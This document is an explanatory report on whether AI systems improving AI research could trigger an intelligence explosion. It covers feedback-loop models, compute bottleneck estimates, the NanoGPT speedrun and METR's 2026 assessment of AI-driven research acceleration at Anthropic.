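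*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms. It defines a reproduction number, similar to k in Fermi's reactor, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. In its simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing whether the feedback amplifies itself. The number may also rise above 1, the point at which the feedback amplifies itself, before anyone sees progress accelerate.

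Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". It is least sure how far software could improve before reaching its limits. It guessed that training the first AI able to automate research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Brains are probably far from ideal learners too, because people live too briefly to see much data and spend most of their time on things irrelevant to their work. Forethought concluded that software could become between a million times and ten million billion times as efficient. The largest past gain it could find was a roughly hundredfold drop in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2.

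Some of the other assumptions are cautious, especially that computing power would stop growing. Others may be too generous, since earlier AI systems might have used up more of the easy improvements than Forethought allowed for. Forethought tested this with a version in which AI takes over research gradually. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32%, probably because this version started with a higher r and more room for improvement. Forethought thinks progress 30 times as fast as today's would, in every version, require a completely new approach to AI.

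### Better chips and more factories

AI could also speed itself up by improving the hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips, as in a speed explosion, and another in which AI and robots build more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last.

The two hardware loops are also slower than the software loop, in which an improvement can take effect as soon as a company has trained the next model. A completely new way of making chips takes especially long to develop. For example, Ord says it could take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that factories use to print the finest circuits. The loop that increases chip production has the longest delays of the three because it requires new factories.

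Diminishing returns seem to be less of a problem for hardware than for software. In earlier work that Eth and Davidson cite, Davidson estimated that r for computer hardware has historically been about 7. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, it was about 5, so the cost of computing power halved five times each time cumulative research spending doubled. Both figures may be somewhat too high. With an r of 5 and no delays, each doubling of computing power per dollar would take 0.57 times as long as the last. In practice, manufacturing delays would prevent doublings from speeding up this much.

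Money can drive the production loop without a breakthrough in research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office employee. If that work earned $20 or even $200 an hour, investors would spend trillions of dollars on making more such chips, and the revenue would fund the next ones. Doubling computing power would also let a company both run more AI workers and train better ones. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the software loop.

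A weak software loop could still contribute to an explosion, because the loops reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research in several industries with the investment that growth makes possible. In its simple simulation, AI did all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Ord's objection applies here too, so six years is better read as the time by which growth would be extremely fast. That is still much slower than a strong software loop, which would take months.

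### When AI does only part of the research

These estimates mostly assume that AI already does all the research. People still do much of it, so another question is whether today's feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress gets faster as AI improves even if the number of human researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stay the same.

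They split the loop into three links:

- How much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- How much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve
- How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its result when its cause increases by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1. The first elasticity is essentially r without the adjustments for new abilities. If AI did all the research and better software only meant more copies, the other two would multiply to 1, so r would again have to be above 1.

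For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives an elasticity of 1. For the second, they use Epoch AI's general ability index, on which a model gains one point from roughly 15% more efficiency or computing power. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%.

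Nobody has measured this last effect properly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff's figure is too high, so the feedback was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration during that period.

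However, the result depends heavily on the first link. One of the other estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. If research effort grew faster than they assumed, as the rapid growth of AI coding at OpenAI suggests, the threshold would be higher than 15%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point.

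The calculation also leaves out money. The fuller model adds the strength of the loops through revenue, chips and data to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the others together added 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, though more slowly than if the software loop alone were enough.

A total above 1 wouldn't show how long the acceleration would last. The steps that AI couldn't improve would eventually hold back the rest, as with partly automated chip development. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

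The acceleration might also be limited to AI research and other tasks that are easy to check, much as Reed expects. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI with narrow abilities might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would quickly improve its other abilities.

Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called their figures "very loose" in METR (2026), a note on an earlier version of the paper. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

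## Whether computing power limits self-improvement

In simulations of a software explosion, a company gets hundreds or thousands of times as much research labour but no more chips. Researchers usually have to train AI models to find out which ideas will improve them, and training takes chips. If chips limit a company's progress, a million AI researchers might achieve little more than a thousand, because nearly all of them would be waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to such an explosion.

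AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

### How easily researchers can replace chips

Economists would describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. Here the two inputs are research labour (L) and research compute (K), the computing power a company uses for experiments. If both have equal weight and the elasticity is σ, the usual formula for total research effort is:

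Research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | A million times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
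| 2 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same computing power does only twice as much research, and adding more researchers achieves almost nothing. At an elasticity of 1, each doubling of the workforce increases research output by about 41%, whatever its starting size. At 2, researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for example by planning experiments more carefully or learning more from old results.

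Any elasticity below 1 implies an upper limit, but it can be very high. At 0.9, a company could make a lot of progress before the shortage of chips stopped it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculated when software progress would explode. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, it explodes whenever r, the returns to software research, is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and labour and compute have equal weight, r must be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, no value of r is enough, and an explosion would require ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed team of people could cause one without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

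### Opposite answers from the same companies

They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If its relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of 2 will buy four times as much computing power per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will buy only 1.4 times as much.

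This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers seemed to be a very good substitute for chips. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which replaced chips with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

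Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't change either result if it had stayed the same throughout, but a ratio that changed over time could overturn both.

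The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar. However, 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose 2026 paper calls their findings inconclusive.

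### What the past decade suggests

Past growth in compute and staff provides a rougher test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at leading companies have recently grown two- or threefold a year. Suppose a company starts with a good balance of compute and staff, then quadruples its research compute and doubles its staff every year. After ten years, it has about a million times the compute and a thousand times the staff. At an elasticity of 0.5, staff would be so scarce relative to compute that doubling the compute again would increase research effort by only 0.05%.

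We would expect such a company to spend almost its whole research budget on people. But by one estimate, researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of training leading models. So an elasticity as low as 0.5 between labour and raw computing power seems unlikely.

This argument doesn't work against the version that counts large experiments. The largest models grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of experiments near their size may hardly have changed. But if that number stayed the same and extra staff couldn't help without more experiments, software progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe past progress as smooth and steady, which seems to count against a strict limit, unless much of the measured progress came from something other than research.

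### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised this possibility in February 2026. Ho reviewed estimates of how quickly software improvements reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. His best guess was that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Using tenfold instead of threefold makes a software explosion more likely, as it does in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

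However, Ho doubted that new algorithms could explain such rapid progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should need about a millionth as much as GPT-2 for the same ability, yet the two models are not very different in design.

Better training data probably explains part of the gain. Another part may come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. When they used 10^15 arithmetic operations for training, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times as many operations, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of that gain comes from two changes,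 the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new discoveries came from applying a few old ones with more computing power. AI researchers with a fixed set of chips wouldn't get those gains. Existing estimates of r count those gains as research progress, so they make an explosion look more likely than it is.

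The evidence for this explanation is thin. Gundlach's largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend across another five powers of ten. But a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reached a similar conclusion from a review of past research and some small tests. It found that the biggest past advances in algorithms had required large amounts of computing power to develop and validate.

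Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. If computing power stays at 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles the model's ability, but improving them from 100 to a million adds nothing. They also suggest why this limit might not hold. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with less computing power, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

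Ho finds the overall effect unclear. AI ability had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale. AI systems might therefore cause an intelligence explosion by building better practice tasks for their successors. Ho still leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would prevent one. He gives about a 15% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

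### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, so each new record comes from better software. METR (2026) studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that works out to more than sixfold a year.

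But contestants took most of the gain from work done elsewhere.

| Source of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | 3.0 times |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times |

In the early months, contestants were mostly catching up with the latest research, some of which required far more than eight chips. The contest therefore doesn't show how much progress they could have made without that research. METR also cites two analyses of training efficiency at this small scale, which found that the number of arithmetic operations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. That is much slower than most estimates for larger models, as one would expect if many advances mainly help at large scale.

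But small experiments can sometimes lead to ideas that work at full scale. Muon, a method of adjusting a model during training, was invented in the contest and later helped Chinese developers train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are vastly larger models.

AI agents share the credit with people for four of the records. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep new idea, though they looked much like other recent records. One agent system found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. METR doesn't know how much people guided the agents, how many attempts failed, or how much computing power the agents used.

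Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR experiment that measured what more spending on agents would achieve in the contest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human work. The agents' budget also covered chips for experiments, so a lack of good ideas, rather than of chips, seems to have limited their gains.

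### Getting more from the same chips

AI systems could get more useful results from a fixed supply of chips by choosing better experiments than human researchers do. Suppose one in ten experiments chosen by humans produces a useful result. If half of the experiments chosen by AI did, the same chips would produce five times as many useful results. Better choices alone could raise the number at most tenfold, since every experiment would then be useful.

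Smaller tests leave more room for improvement. A company with enough chips for ten full-size experiments could run 10,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. If AI learned to draw equally reliable conclusions from tests a tenth of that size, the company could run 100,000. The XLab findings suggest that this would be hard for the most important advances, but Muon shows that it is sometimes possible.

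More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and the number of experiments could then grow together, so it would matter less that one can't replace the other. But so far, companies have used the freed computing power to train more capable models, and a full-size experiment on those models takes as many chips as before. To run more experiments near the size of its largest model, a company would have to stop making that model more capable for a while.

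Experiments also take time. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that many steps in a training run can't start until earlier ones have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each one takes just as long unless the technology improves.

Trammell adds that a million researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results. AI systems can share code and records instantly, which should make this easier for them than for people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. If the tools for coordinating AI researchers improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows, an explosion would be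 slower than the usual models predict, or might not happen at all.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

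The managers' answers might be weak evidence about the elasticity, because different elasticities have similar effects when the change in labour is small. In the formula above, doubling the labour raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Few managers could estimate their own team's progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. An experiment with a large change in labour would be much more informative, since ten times the labour would raise research effort 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.3-fold at an elasticity of 2.

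AI agents make such large changes affordable. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before its agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The period needs to stay fixed because progress on a long project also slows as the easy ideas run out.

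A contest on eight chips can't show whether the results would hold for the largest models. Ho wants researchers to repeat experiments like Gundlach's with far more computing power, and to measure the effects of better data and later training. Gundlach's team used small models partly because it had few chips. AI companies have many more, and METR thinks they could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues most want to see how quickly each company's algorithms are improving and how the company divides its research budget among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

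## How far AI has sped up AI research by late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this feedback loop so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of the evidence for either conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

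### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems.

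METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, so in one year the company had made progress that would have taken roughly two years at the old rate.

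| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The choice of method matters more than the noise in the data, because a figure of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores would be more reliable.

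The scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. Public models alone would allow that reading, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newest internal models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

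### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has multiplied it by about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

The guess applies to the pace in October 2026, not to how the acceleration began. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

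Karthik Tadepalli thinks the 80% is too high. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Some of the credit should then go to the chips. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

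Labour includes work by both people and AI. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so neither input imposes a hard limit.

| Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| Unchanged | 4.7 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |

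To double software progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive. If the company also doubled its research compute, making them twice as productive would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and about 36% to research compute, so neither would account for most of it.

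METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That doesn't answer Tadepalli, because the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list other uses of computing power, including running experiments at various scales, generating artificial data and training models that companies never release.

However, Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on records of what it did. The company also needs chips to train its models and serve its customers, which limits how many it can use for experiments. If AI made labour four times as productive but Anthropic only doubled its research compute, labour would get 71% of the credit, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 57%.

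Epoch AI's Josh You (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic could therefore afford a large increase in research compute. But a steady fourfold annual rise can't explain an acceleration, since rising compute already supported the earlier pace. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than it used to, and total spending doesn't show whether it did.

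Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with what the extra chips contributed. One could reasonably do so, since the chips were worth buying because AI gave researchers more ideas to test. Separating the two still matters for forecasts. If Anthropic ran short of chips, the next doubling of labour would speed up software progress by only about 46%.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

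Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on both software and training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress.

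If software and training compute used to contribute equally to AI progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Cotra then assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally for software. If compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement in software, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the autumn of 2026 is therefore a tenfold gain in labour, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passed.

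Tadepalli's objection greatly changes this calculation. If research compute grew in step with labour, a two- to threefold increase in each would be enough at the start, instead of a four- to ninefold increase in labour alone. Cotra's tenfold figure would then be far too high.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models give a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier staff estimate of four times when they judged that the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself. Their threshold was a gain of 15% per index point. If the two staff figures are comparable, the rise from four to twelve would meet that threshold only if the models had improved by fewer than about eight index points in between.

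But staff reports of their own productivity are weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey had too few participants, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, but only because of other evidence.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median for speed was 3 times. With one wording, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

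The estimate for March 2025 seems to conflict with an experiment METR ran between February and June of that year, in which experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 to see how this had changed, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable.

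The main problem was that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of the work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate AI's value. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit people willing to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on each task when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

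Records of finished work avoid errors of memory, but they measure research only indirectly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under those assumptions, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

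Greenblatt had been more sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took the fourfold claim to mean that an hour of work with AI was as useful as four hours without it, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. He thought this very unlikely, and said he would expect powerful AI much sooner if he believed it. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

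### How the forecasts moved

METR's assessment had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The 1.7-fold estimate also put AI's effect on research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had judged in July that overall progress was behind the scenario.

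The forecasters mainly predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

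| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
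| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | 2027, if such an explosion happens |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree closely, but they are less independent than they appear in the table. Several use Anthropic's own figures, and the last one starts from METR's estimate, so an error in those numbers would move many of the dates together.

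The full model is a particular problem because it had given the present situation a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues kept only the rare runs that matched METR's estimate. In most of those runs, AI already chose experiments as well as a typical human researcher by September 2026, which is partly why the forecast is so early. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later because the remaining runs showed slower growth. They looked for causes of the model's error, such as bad inputs or a flawed structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

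Filtering the runs this way treats the 1.7 as a fact, but METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. Suppose someone gave a speed-up as large as 1.7 a 4% chance before seeing METR's findings, and thought those findings were ten times as likely if it was real as if it wasn't. That person should now give it about a 29% chance. Lifland and colleagues clearly trust METR's findings more than this, or their own model less. The simple extrapolations don't depend on the model, and most of them still point to 2027.

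Cotra's more dramatic extrapolation is that if AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this naive. It assumes that the feedback outpaces the rising difficulty of research, as in the models with an r above 1, and that it keeps doing so for months. METR's main estimate does not establish either assumption. A doubling of the pace could also come from one large improvement whose effect then levels off.

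According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. This is relevant to the second assumption, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Forecasting an unbroken trend through 2027 might therefore be reasonable for someone who had read the unredacted version, but much less well supported for everyone else.

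### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. First, the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, this is plausibly caused by AI taking over research rather than by faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

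Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's estimates don't quite settle whether the first condition is met, since they allow for speeds well below and well above two. Tadepalli's objection concerns the second condition, because research compute is one of the other inputs. If added compute explains a large part of the acceleration, the company would have to decide whether to count chips that were worth adding only because AI could use them.

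The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

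No method in use can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that applies its own threshold to private data can avoid declaring it crossed for some time without saying anything false.

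Anthropic has since proposed to publish more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The computing figures could help test Tadepalli's argument if Anthropic reported research compute separately and over time. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

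No comparable public assessment covers the other leading developers, so nobody can say whether Anthropic is typical. Even in October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called an account of how companies pursue self-improving AI "a rare look".

### Tasks without clear answers

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a definite goal and a way to check whether the model reached it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR says it is uncertain how its measure relates to broader real-world ability.

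Well-specified tasks are also the easiest for models to practise on, so if Reed is right that models need practice, their other abilities may have improved no faster than before. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's both lean towards tasks that a computer can check. Benjamin Todd's best guess (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and long-running agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd considers coding more important than mathematics for starting a feedback loop, so a narrow index may still be a good guide to whether AI research is speeding up.

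It is a worse guide to how far the loop can go, because researchers also have to choose which problems deserve months of work, and nobody can tell whether they chose well until much later. METR's finding about the most important parts of model training suggests that people still contribute something there that AI can't yet replace. The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI will soon take over this work too.

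Better tests would help, but they are getting harder to build. Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum on the tests it uses, which can hide further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure, even in public models. As long as the index consists mostly of tasks with known answers, it could rise just as fast whether Claude is learning to have good ideas or only getting quicker at carrying out other people's.

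## What a superintelligence could do, and the limits on it

A system could reach the same test score through better ideas or quicker work, but each would make it powerful in a different way. Bostrom therefore distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however fast they work.

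### An example of each form

*From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because five hours would give it nearly six years of thinking time. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of work in one working day. But the outside world would seem to slow by the same factor. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-minute wait for a reply would feel like a week, and a ten-week experiment on living cells would feel like 1,900 years.

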